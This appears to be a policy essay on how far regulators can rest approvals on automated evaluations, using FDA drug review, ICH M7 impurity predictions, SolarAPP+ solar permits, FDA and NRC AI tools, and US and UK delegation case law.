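# Resting regulatory approval on automated evaluations: reliance, audit and accountable decisions

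## What it means to rest an approval on an automated evaluation

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a drug, fly an aircraft or release a product until a public official gives permission, and the company seeking permission must supply most of the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The official act of permission is the approval decision, and the company asking for it is the applicant. The accountable official is the named person who has legal power to decide, and who must give reasons and answer questions about them.

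An automated evaluation is a test or assessment whose result comes mainly from software. An approval rests on one when the result at least partly determines the official's decision, and most of the difficulty lies in how much. Reliance ranges from very slight, as when an official glances at a computer's prediction alongside a stack of laboratory reports, to complete, as when an official approves whatever passes, however the law describes the official's role.

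### A ban, an applicant and an official who can err

The United States began regulating drugs by approval after a disaster, which *Certified Safe* recounts. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company started selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had cleared the liquid on tests of flavour, appearance and fragrance. No one tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths, when a laboratory found that it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required clinical trials of whether the drug works. Today an applicant submits results from preclinical studies and several phases of trials, and a team of FDA reviewers has six to ten months to decide. The Federal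 Aviation Administration handles new aircraft designs in a similar way. It agrees with the manufacturer on ground and flight tests for a prototype, and approves the design once the results show that it meets the rules.

In both cases the applicant knows the product better than the official does. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this relationship as a game. A firm has a product of uncertain quality, but knows more about that quality than the regulator does. At each step the firm can pay for an experiment whose result both sides see, submit the product, or drop it. If the regulator approves, the firm gains the product's quality, *x*, less its costs, and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is her extra caution. She wants to approve only when she expects *x* to exceed *k*, while the firm is willing to sell products that fall short of that standard.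 She can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but products just under the standard still reach her, and she can rarely tell them from products that meet it.

Experiments help the regulator in this model because she sees every result. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) likewise assumes experiments that are "observable, unbiased, and non-anticipable". Roughly, the regulator can see them, they do not favour either answer, and nobody knows the outcome beforehand. A large clinical trial comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an automated test that a company can run fifty times on its own computers before applying for approval may fail all three.

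The official can approve something that she should have refused (a false approval) or refuse something that she should have approved (a false refusal). Carpenter and Ting call these Type I and Type II errors, and count delay of a good product as a Type II error. Their example of a false approval is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed double the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to its use in place of similar drugs. Their example of a false refusal is the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic of the FDA blamed this delay for over 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting add that the estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they knew of no replication. It is generally harder to count the people whom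 a missing drug would have saved than those whom an approved drug harmed, and this probably makes officials more inclined to refuse.

### Predictions, graded tests and machine readers

A computed prediction takes the place of a measurement that nobody has made. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance, gives examples such as models that reduce the number of animal toxicity studies or predict how a drug moves through the body. The agency asks whether such a model is credible for a particular "context of use", meaning its specific role in answering a specific question. Showing that a model predicts liver toxicity well does not make it credible for predicting effects on heart rhythm. A model trained on unrepresentative data may also give misleading predictions on the question it was built to answer.

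In an automatically graded test, an evaluator runs the product itself. The evaluator gives an AI model several hundred tasks, and an automated grader, often another language model, marks each answer right or wrong, safe or unsafe. The evaluator then compares the score with an approval threshold, the value at which a result counts as a pass. The grader may mark answers incorrectly, or the tasks may bear little resemblance to what users will ask for.

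An AI system that reviews a file reads what the applicant wrote and does not examine the product itself. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a generative AI tool. According to Reuters' *US FDA launches AI tool to reduce time taken for scientific reviews* (2025), Elsa can summarise reports of side effects, and the agency was already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and identify targets for inspection. A fluent summary of side-effect reports can still leave out an important one.

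AI therefore appears in approval regulation both as a reviewer and as a product under review, and public debate tends to confuse the two. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* covers on one page both the FDA's growing use of AI on its own files and a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that future AI systems might go through a safety evaluation before release "like an FDA drug". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the comparison with aircraft. He wants mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. An AI reviewer may misread the evidence,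 and perhaps no test of an AI product can show what it will do when millions of people use it. Both problems arise when an official approves one language model because another marked its answers.

### How far the drug model carries over to AI

*Certified Safe* makes a fair case that aircraft certification carries over quite well to AI. AI development, like aircraft development, passes through distinct phases where a regulator can require approval, and few companies build models capable enough to need review. But a regulator certifies against a written list of requirements, and *Certified Safe*, citing Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?*, concedes that a sufficiently complete list is hard to write because AI's risks are new. Even with such a list, the applicant would struggle to devise experiments showing that its model meets each requirement.

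This doubt applies more strongly to automated evaluations than to most evidence, because software checks only what someone has told it to check. Massengill's liquid passed every test on its maker's list. Those tests may have measured flavour accurately, but running more of them, faster, would have saved nobody. A human reviewer with a wide brief could at least ask what was in the solvent.

The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* makes a different criticism, that review before sale is insufficient for AI medical devices because many of them behave unpredictably in ways that emerge only in use. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that the applicant's advantage is unusually large in AI because private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work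 for the companies that build them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* observes that drug approval weighs safety and efficacy together, while AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether the systems work. That omission makes it hard to estimate the harm of a false refusal, which is the lost benefit of a product that works.

These points don't rule out approval regulation for AI, but they suggest that regulators should give a test result less weight when deciding whether to approve an AI system than they would give a result of the same apparent quality for a drug.

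### Degrees of reliance

The degree of reliance is how much of the approval decision the automated result determines. The FDA's draft guidance uses a similar concept, "model influence", which C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) explains as how much the model's evidence contributes relative to all the other evidence. The agency considers it together with "decision consequence", which is how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong.

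At the bottom of the scale, the result has no formal weight. *US FDA's Elsa AI Platform Is Not Guiding Regulatory Decisions, Official Says* (Kelly, 2025) reported an FDA official's statement in June 2025 that AI would play no part in drug approval decisions. That may describe the rules more accurately than the practice. A reviewer who reads Elsa's summary of the side effects and skips the originals relies on the summary not to have left out anything important. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, also makes reviewers more likely to rely on the summary.

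At the next level of reliance, the reviewer treats the result as one piece of evidence among others. For example, a model predicts a drug's concentration in the blood of patients with kidney disease, and the reviewer compares the prediction with measurements from the trials. If they disagree, she can weigh one against the other.

A presumption goes further, because the result stands unless someone rebuts it. Drug regulators already work this way with impurities, the traces of other chemicals that manufacturing leaves in a medicine. Some impurities damage DNA, and the standard way to detect them is a laboratory test on bacteria. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), part of an international set of guidelines, accepts that a molecule's structure is useful for predicting the result of that test. Companies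 run two kinds of software, one built on rules that experts wrote and one on statistical patterns. If neither raises an alert, the impurity is considered to be of no mutagenic concern, and the company doesn't have to run the bacterial test. If there is an alert, the company can run the test or keep the impurity below a safe level. An expert can overrule the software, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) questions and answers* states that a result from the bacterial test takes precedence over the prediction.

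At the highest level of reliance, the evaluation's result is the decision. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* quotes an example from the FDA draft in which a model is the "sole determinant" of whether a trial participant goes home or stays in hospital for monitoring. The FDA rates both the model's influence and the decision's consequence as high, because a high-risk patient sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction there. That decision concerns care within a trial, and an example of an approval made this way has to come from a proposal. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body that would test the most capable models, at first voluntarily. Developers would later have to pass its assessment before deploying a model in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan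 to stop AI from breaking the world*.

### The same test on 1,000 applications

Suppose 1,000 applications arrive and 50 of the products are unsafe. An automated test catches 90% of the unsafe products and passes 95% of the safe ones, and the official always follows the result.

| | Unsafe products | Safe products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes, official approves | 5 | about 902 | about 907 |
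| Test fails, official refuses | 45 | about 48 | about 93 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Five unsafe products get through, and about half of the refusals are wrong. The second figure surprises people who hear "95%" and expect one refusal in twenty to be a mistake. It is that high because safe products far outnumber unsafe ones, so a small error rate on 950 safe products produces about as many refusals as a high catch rate on 50 unsafe ones.

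Whether this is a good test depends on how much harm its errors do. Suppose one false approval does as much harm as *L* false refusals. Measured in false refusals, the total harm is then 5*L* + 48 if the official follows the test, 50*L* if she approves everything, and 950 if she refuses everything. Following the test is better than approving everything once *L* is slightly above 1, but it is better than refusing everything only while *L* is below about 180. Above that, a pass is too weak a reason to approve anything, and the official needs further evidence before she approves.

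A test like this could work well for drug impurities, because the amounts of impurity are tiny and a false alarm means the company has to run a laboratory test or control its process more tightly. The same percentages would be far from adequate for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon, because a single false approval could do more harm than thousands of false refusals.

Wrongful refusals are also easier to find than wrongful approvals. Refused applicants complain, and a specialist who rereads the 93 refused files can find and approve the 48 good products among them. Finding the 5 bad products among the approvals would mean rechecking 907 files with no complaints to start from. A regulator that mainly worries about wrongful refusals can therefore use the test as a first screen and have a specialist reread the refusals, but this does not catch wrongful approvals.

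The share of refusals that are wrong and the number of unsafe products approved also depend on the mix of applications. If only 5 of the 1,000 products were unsafe, more than nine in ten refusals would be wrong. If 300 were unsafe, 30 of them would be approved. The mix can change because firms decide what to submit by guessing what the regulator will do, which is the main point of Carpenter and Ting. A test that worked well on last year's applications may therefore be applied to a different mix of products once firms know that it decides approval.

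### Auditability

The 90% and the 95% assumed in the arithmetic are, in practice, estimates. A small sample or a faulty grader can make them inaccurate, and the official often gets them from the party that ran the test, so she needs some way to check them.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of AI systems for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards. An evaluation is auditable to the extent that someone other than the evaluator can inspect, repeat and contest its result. The conditions they list are documentation, data whose origin an outsider can trace, and access to logs and details of the model. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how it works. Both help an auditor,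 but an auditor who doesn't know why a neural network gives a certain prediction may still be able to rerun the same version on the same data and check whether it reproduces the reported figure.

A published score can be impossible to check. If a company announces that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests but does not release the requests, the grader or the configuration (the exact version, with its instructions, tools and safeguards), the public has no way to dispute the figure. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to set out their justifications, assumptions and limitations as well, so that readers can interpret and criticise the results.

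A test's accuracy is also separate from whether outsiders can check it. A classified test may be excellent, but nobody outside can tell. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary of June 2026, complained that the American government was in effect licensing advanced AI models through a classified testing programme whose requirements nobody knew. A test can also be open but inaccurate, such as a simple checking program that anyone can download and rerun but that is wrong a third of the time. This open test is easier to correct than a classified one, because an applicant who is rejected can show where it went wrong.

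*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, found that 69.0% of the documents assessed accuracy and capability, 56.9% transparency, 19.0% explainability and 12.1% auditability. Some of the gap between accuracy and auditability may only reflect labelling, since an auditor with full access has little reason to list access among the qualities assessed. But an official who receives only a test's accuracy figure cannot tell whether the test lets through 5 unsafe products or 25.

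## Deciding which approvals can rest on a machine's result

How far an official should rely on an automated test depends as much on the nature of the decision as on the test's accuracy, so she can work out much of the answer before she sees a score. Many American building departments let software issue permits for rooftop solar panels, while officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission insist that experts check whatever AI produces. Most of the difference comes from five factors: whether someone can write the standard as a rule, whether the regulator knows how past cases turned out, whether it can undo a false approval, who suffers from one, and whether the same error would repeat across every file.

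### Five questions about the decision

Software works best on a standard that someone can write down as a rule, such as a minimum age of 18 or much of a wiring code. A requirement that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks can't be reduced to a rule in this way. A language model can give an opinion on whether a drug meets it, but that opinion can be checked only against the opinions of other reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a similar distinction. The country's special rules for automated decisions cover software that replaces or assists judgment, but not software that applies straightforward criteria from a law. They also cover software whose criteria people devised from their own experience and discretion. Covering such software seems right, because a programmer who turns a vague standard into a precise one has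 made a policy choice, even if it later looks like a technical detail.

A clear rule is of limited use if nobody can find out how often the software misapplies it. The 90% and 95% in the earlier example of 1,000 applications could only come from cases in which someone had established the truth by other means, such as a laboratory test for a chemical. Regulators have few such cases for reactor designs, because serious accidents are rare and no regulator has a large sample of designs that it licensed by mistake. A regulator can compare the software's conclusions with its own past decisions, but this measures how often the software agrees with earlier reviewers, including when they were wrong.

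The official also needs to ask what happens after a false approval. A city can order an installer to rewire a roof, but nobody can recall a language model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Many cases lie in between, such as Vioxx. Merck could take the drug off the market, but this did nothing for the patients who had already had heart attacks. Being able to reverse an approval helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake before it does much harm.

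An official should demand more evidence when the people at risk from a false approval had no part in the application. An applicant that would itself be harmed has a reason to describe its product accurately, but if the harm would fall on patients or neighbours, the applicant has more to gain from submitting a borderline product and hoping that it passes the test.

Software differs most from human reviewers in how consistently it repeats a mistake. Suppose 200 applications share a defect and should all fail. Twenty reviewers divide them up, and each reviewer overlooks the defect 2% of the time. On average they wrongly approve 4, and if their mistakes are unrelated, they will approve more than 10 in fewer than one in 300 such batches. Now suppose one program reads all 200, with a 2% chance of having a flaw that makes it overlook the defect every time. The average is still 4 wrong approvals,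 but there is a 2% chance that the program approves all 200 and a 98% chance that it approves none.

A flaw in the software would also be easier to correct than scattered human mistakes, which an auditor would have to find one at a time. If the flaw exists, an auditor who reopens any one of the 200 files will find it, and one correction will prevent all the later errors. But an agency gets this benefit only if someone reopens some of the approved files, so a later check is worth more when a machine makes the decision than when people do.

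Averaging the answers to these five questions would be a mistake. A precise rule doesn't compensate for irreversible harm, nor does a long record of past outcomes compensate for the risk that a single failure could kill thousands of people.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires its departments to answer similar questions before they automate a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or assist with administrative decisions about clients. The government's guide gives authorising a new medicine as an example of such a decision.

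A department starts with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about impact for up to 52. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long effects last and whether they can be reversed. The remaining points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The system is assigned to one of four levels based on its score as a percentage of the maximum. In the table below, the score ranges come from the questionnaire as it stood in May 2026, and the other columns come from the directive's 2023 text.

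| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No one in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | No one in particular |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
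| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a human intervenes. From Level II upwards, the department must consult at least one qualified expert about the system, or at least two at Level IV, and publish the review or a summary of it.

This is much better than leaving each department to decide for itself, but adding up the points can place a system with severe effects at too low a level. A system that scored the full 52 for impact and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II, where no human has to take part. Real systems with such severe effects would probably also score points under other headings. Still, an official who borrows the method should treat irreversible harm as a sufficient reason for a human decision, whatever the total.

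A department's score is also lower when it doesn't know the answer to a question, because the instructions tell it to choose the option with the fewest points. A department that has never examined its supplier's algorithm may therefore get a lower level than one that examined it and found problems. Telling departments to choose the option with the most points would be safer and would give them a reason to find out the answer.

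Precautions can also lower the risk score. A further 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, privacy, audit trails and similar measures. A department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score. For example, a system with 90 of the 169 risk points (53%) is Level III. The discount reduces its score to 76.5 points (45%), which is Level II, so the rules no longer require a human to make the final decision. Good records and wide consultation may well make a system safer, but they don't make its decisions easier to reverse.

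The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A consultation draft from the previous November, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III but described the human's role in more detail. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the higher levels, they would also review its recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". The draft also proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct the system. The draft wording is better because under the 2023 text an official could arguably make the "final decision" by signing whatever the machine recommended.

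### Chemical predictions in place of a laboratory test

Under ICH M7, the guideline on drug impurities, a company can rely on two computer models instead of a test on bacteria. The models only predict the result of that one test. Chemists have run it on many molecules, so they can compare the predictions with real results.

The guideline sorts impurities into five classes, and the predictions mostly help to separate Class 3 from Class 5. Class 3 contains impurities with a suspicious structure unrelated to the drug's structure and no test data. Class 5 contains those with no suspicious structure, or with enough data to dismiss the suspicion. An impurity belongs in Class 4 if the drug or a related compound has the same suspicious feature and has already tested negative. Laboratory evidence on a close relative can therefore outweigh an alert.

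Both models should meet validation principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also sets standards for testing chemicals. There are five of these principles:

- The model has a defined endpoint, so everyone knows which effect it predicts.
- Its algorithm is unambiguous, so that someone else can obtain the same prediction.
- It has a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of molecule for which its predictions hold.
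- Its developers report suitable measures of how well it fits the data it learned from, how stable it is and how well it predicts new cases.
- If possible, it has a mechanistic interpretation, which here means a chemical reason why the structure would damage DNA.

The domain of applicability is probably the easiest of these to neglect. Software may raise no alert because a molecule is harmless, or because the software does not cover molecules like it. An expert reviewer can tell which is the case, and that is a large part of the argument for expert review. An expert who overrules a prediction has to explain why and provide supporting information.

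Using two models helps to the extent that they fail on different molecules. If each misses 20% of mutagenic impurities and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same impurities, the figure stays at 20%. A model built on expert rules and one built on statistical patterns ought to make somewhat different errors, although both may draw on the same published experiments. Using two models also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless molecules, and these errors are also unrelated, at least one model will flag about 28% of them.

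The measured results come from two surveys of American and European drug companies, reported in *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* while the guideline was still a draft. Most companies relied mainly on a rule-based system. At every participating company, at least 78% of the molecules this software cleared were in fact negative. The figure often rose above 90% with an expert review, a second model or both.

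These percentages depend partly on how common mutagenic molecules were in each company's sample. If one impurity in five is mutagenic, a program that clears every molecule will be right 80% of the time. To judge the software, an official needs to know both the share of mutagenic molecules in each sample and how many of them the software flagged. Even at 90%, one clearance in ten is wrong. Regulators can tolerate that error rate more easily here than elsewhere because a positive result in bacteria doesn't prove that a trace of the substance will harm a patient.

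A laboratory test would correct a false clearance, but the company has no duty to run one, so the mistake may last until someone does so for another reason.

### Solar permits without a reviewer

SolarAPP+ goes further by letting software determine the outcome of a permit application. An installer enters the specifications of a rooftop solar system, with or without a battery, and the software checks them against the building and electrical codes. If the design complies, the installer gets approval at once. Either SolarAPP+ issues the permit or the city's permitting system does so after the installer uploads the approved plans. An inspector visits after installation.

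The software accepts only residential systems that meet its eligibility requirements, and ordinary review remains available for the rest. Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024), in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, found that about 43% of permits in participating jurisdictions went through the software. Some local governments delayed adopting it because it conflicted with their own building, electrical, fire or zoning codes, which may differ from even a precise national rule.

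Installers submitted 18,906 projects through SolarAPP+ in 2023. The median project took 33 business days from application to a passed inspection, compared with 47.5 for projects with ordinary permits. By 2024 the number of permits had almost doubled to 37,393, and the typical project finished 12 business days sooner than one with an ordinary permit, according to NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026). NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), developed the software and estimates that it saved cities around 18,400 hours of staff time in 2024.

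The software may not have caused all of the time savings. In 2023 the median ordinary permit spent 7 business days in review, so removing the review should save about 7 days, yet SolarAPP+ projects finished 14.5 days sooner. Revisions to faulty applications, which the 7-day figure excludes, could explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise because efficient installers are more likely to use SolarAPP+. Cook and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since they did not control for differences between the two groups.

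Inspection failures give some indication of quality, and SolarAPP+ has a mixed record on them. In data from seven jurisdictions up to the end of 2021, SolarAPP+ projects failed about 17% of inspections and ordinary projects failed 27%, though NREL described the difference as not significant. For 2022, NREL reported that SolarAPP+ projects failed about 29% less often. In eleven jurisdictions in 2023, however, about 35% of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of ordinary ones.

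Phoenix accounts for most of that reversal. Without it, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ and 26% for ordinary permits, and in seven of the eleven jurisdictions SolarAPP+ did at least as well as ordinary review. But Phoenix issued more SolarAPP+ permits than any other city, so its results are hard to set aside. Overall, the software does not seem to have made inspections go clearly better or worse, and Phoenix should find out why its results differ.

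A failed inspection doesn't always mean that the software approved a bad design, either. Cook and colleagues traced 78% of the identified failures among SolarAPP+ projects to poor workmanship. About 17% involved a missing inspection checklist or an installation that didn't match the approved plan. Some failures had several causes. The failure rate therefore reflects the installers' work more than the software's accuracy in reading the code.

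The rooftop inspection is still a valuable check, because a person looks at the actual wiring before the project is complete. Most mistakes caught at this stage are also cheap to fix. Cook and colleagues estimate that correcting a failure and repeating the inspection costs around $200, assuming eight hours of an installer's or electrician's time. But the inspection is not fully independent of the software, because SolarAPP+ also generates the inspector's checklist and wiring diagrams. If SolarAPP+ approves a design that breaks the code, an inspector who only compares the roof with the plan may pass the installation because the two match. Cities could reduce this risk by having an engineer review a random sample of approved designs from scratch.

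### Faster reviews at the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use AI on much broader tasks. The FDA (2026) explains on its page *FDA and Super Intelligence* that a September 2026 executive order has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name is not evidence that the tools have improved. Older documents keep the old term, so anyone following either agency now has to search for both.

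Officially, the summaries that FDA reviewers get from Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, have no weight in drug approvals. Canada's guide takes a stricter view, which is closer to how people work. If software generates a summary and an officer sees it while making a decision, the system has contributed to that decision and the directive applies.

In July 2025 CNN reported, citing current and former FDA employees, that Elsa had invented studies. Anonymous accounts can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that Elsa depends on a reviewer with enough time and suspicion to look up the references. A search will usually expose an invented study, which makes it one of the easier errors to catch. Reviewers are more likely to miss an omitted side effect, because nothing in the summary prompts them to look for it.

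The nuclear examples concern speed. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the commission's reviews, and *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported that it was shortening them by months. Sall also said the commission was still testing how far automated tools can improve its work.

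The Department of Energy ran a related trial with the NRC, Microsoft, Everstar and two national laboratories. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported that the team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. A department official said the method could transform how industry prepares its submissions "while upholding the highest standards of safety and compliance".

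The trial supports the first half of that statement better than the second. It measured how long a document took to produce, but a quick draft may contain errors that reviewers then spend weeks finding. The trial also tested the use of AI to write the applicant's file. If the regulator's AI then summarises that file, an omission could pass through both. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said that subject experts validate AI outputs throughout. That policy is sensible, but how well it works depends on how many errors the experts catch, and neither the Energy Department's result nor Sall's statement includes that figure.

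### Speed and the quality of decisions

The four cases differ most in what the software has to answer and in how anyone would discover a wrong answer.

| Case | What the software does | How to establish the right answer | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICH M7 predictions | Predicts one laboratory result for one molecule | Run the laboratory test | Expert review, and the test if someone runs it |
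| SolarAPP+ | Checks a standard design against a code | Apply the code by hand | An inspector's visit to every roof |
| Elsa | Picks out what matters in a drug file | Reread the file, and perhaps disagree | A reviewer who goes back to the originals |
| NRC and Energy Department tools | Help to draft or review a reactor file | Expert judgment over a long file | Experts who check the output |

How far a regulator can rely on a program's result depends little on how sophisticated the program is. A rule-based program that searches a molecule for suspicious fragments is primitive compared with a language model, but its result can serve as a presumption because the question is narrow and a laboratory can settle the answer. SolarAPP+ can issue permits because a person inspects the roof afterwards. Elsa can handle a far wider range of material than either, but that breadth makes it hard to measure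 its errors or know where to look for them.

Claims of speed are least informative for tools like Elsa. Suppose a reviewer needs ten hours to read a set of side-effect reports and ten minutes to read a summary of them. If she checks the summary against every report, she saves no time. If she checks it against a tenth of them, she saves almost nine hours, but she will probably miss anything important the summary left out from the rest. Part of the time saved therefore comes from checking less. This may be worthwhile if most of the reading was routine. An agency that says it saved months should be able to name the steps its staff stopped doing and explain how it knows those steps weren't catching anything important.

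SolarAPP+ avoids much of this difficulty because it removes the desk review but keeps the inspections. It saves staff hours, and inspectors still produce a separate, though imperfect, record of what they found on the roof.

The FDA and the NRC could get better evidence about review quality without waiting for a disaster. They could take old files whose problems later came to light, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and randomly assign reviewers to assess them with or without the AI tool. They could then count how many of the known problems each group found, how many false concerns it raised and how long it took. They could also plant errors in copies of ordinary files, which would be especially useful for reactors because real failures are so rare. If the AI group found as many problems in half the time, the agencies would have evidence that the tool speeds up review without causing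 reviewers to miss more problems.

Agencies could also give the software narrower tasks. The question of whether a drug is safe enough is too broad for Elsa to settle, but the FDA could have a tool check whether every serious side effect in the trial database also appears in the applicant's written summary. That question has a definite answer, so the FDA could test the tool on hundreds of old applications where staff have already made the comparison by hand. If the tool proved reliable, reviewers could presume that its list of discrepancies was complete and recheck a random sample of files each month. They would still have to decide whether the benefit was worth the side effects, and the law may not allow them to delegate that decision.

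## What the law lets an official hand over

A statute that creates an approval usually names who may grant it, such as a minister, a commission or the head of an agency. If a test result determines the outcome, a refused applicant, or a competitor of an approved one, can argue that the named official never made the decision. The leading judgments on this argument concern telephone networks, a requisitioned factory, a tax debt and a credit score. None concerns a test of an AI system, so lawyers have to reason by analogy, and some of the answers are predictions.

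### United States: who has the final say

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the main rule on passing decisions to outsiders in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with new competitors, and to consider whether a lack of access would "impair" those competitors. Because conditions varied from place to place, the FCC let state commissions make many of these findings. The state commissions had almost unlimited discretion to define the relevant market, and a company that disagreed with a state's answer had no assurance that the FCC would ever review it.

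The court struck the arrangement down. An agency can normally pass a decision to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but it can't pass one to an outside body, public or private, without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The FCC pointed out that nothing in the statute forbade the arrangement, but the court held that the lack of a prohibition didn't give the agency this power. It reasoned that when an outsider decides, it is less clear who is accountable, and the outsider may pursue its own goals. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits this opinion with bringing order to earlier cases that he had found "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk.

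Outsiders can still contribute in three ways. An agency can make another body's decision a condition of its own approval, if the two are reasonably connected. For example, a federal official could require drivers on the Fire Island seashore to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. An outsider can also gather facts, as when a federal agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres but kept the power to certify them. An outsider can also give advice, as long as the agency makes the final decision and doesn't "rubber-stamp" the recommendation.

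The closest precedent for an automated evaluation is probably a 1977 case the court discussed, about a federal board that certified pension actuaries. Applicants could pass either the board's own exam or one that a private actuarial society ran. The arrangement was lawful because the board supervised the whole process and had only created a shortcut to meeting one of its own requirements. A contractor that runs a fixed test and reports the score is much like the actuarial society. If the contractor also decides how safe is safe enough, it looks more like the state commissions.

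In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* made it harder to win a challenge claiming that an agency merely rubber-stamps a private body's work. The FCC runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company projects the fund's revenues and expenses each quarter, and the FCC uses the projections to set the rate that telephone carriers must pay. The challengers complained that the FCC approved these figures automatically. The Court answered that it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". How often the agency revised them was not the legal question. A low rate of revision is also hard to interpret, since the two bodies may have settled their disagreements informally beforehand, or the task may leave little to disagree about.

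Accepting a contractor's result 998 times in 1,000 therefore does not by itself show that an official has unlawfully handed over the decision. But the Administrator had a narrow job. It could not make policy, it had to ask the FCC whenever a rule was unclear, and anyone it harmed could have the FCC consider the matter afresh. An evaluator that writes its own tasks and chooses the pass mark has much more freedom. The Supreme Court was also applying the Constitution's limits on private power, whereas the D.C. Circuit was deciding what an agency may do under its statute. The older ban on rubber-stamping probably survives, although a challenger will now need better evidence than approval statistics.

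Neither judgment quite covers software that an agency runs itself. A challenger would more likely argue that the program's result doesn't support the decision, since a program is not an outside party. That distinction is less clear if a vendor wrote the automated grader and keeps its workings secret, because the vendor may have made choices that the agency never considered.

### United Kingdom: acting in the minister's name

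During the Second World War, the Commissioners of Works requisitioned a food manufacturer's factory. A civil servant had made the decision, and the company objected that the commissioners had never considered it themselves. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own and involves no delegation. The minister remains answerable to Parliament for it.

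No leading case appears to have settled whether the Carltona principle extends to software. A respectable argument for extending it is that a minister is answerable for her department's computers just as she is for its staff, and that an official who uses a calculator has not handed a decision to it. The argument against is that the principle assumes the minister can choose a competent official, question him and discipline him if he does badly, and she can't do any of this with a program. The argument against seems stronger wherever the decision needs judgment.

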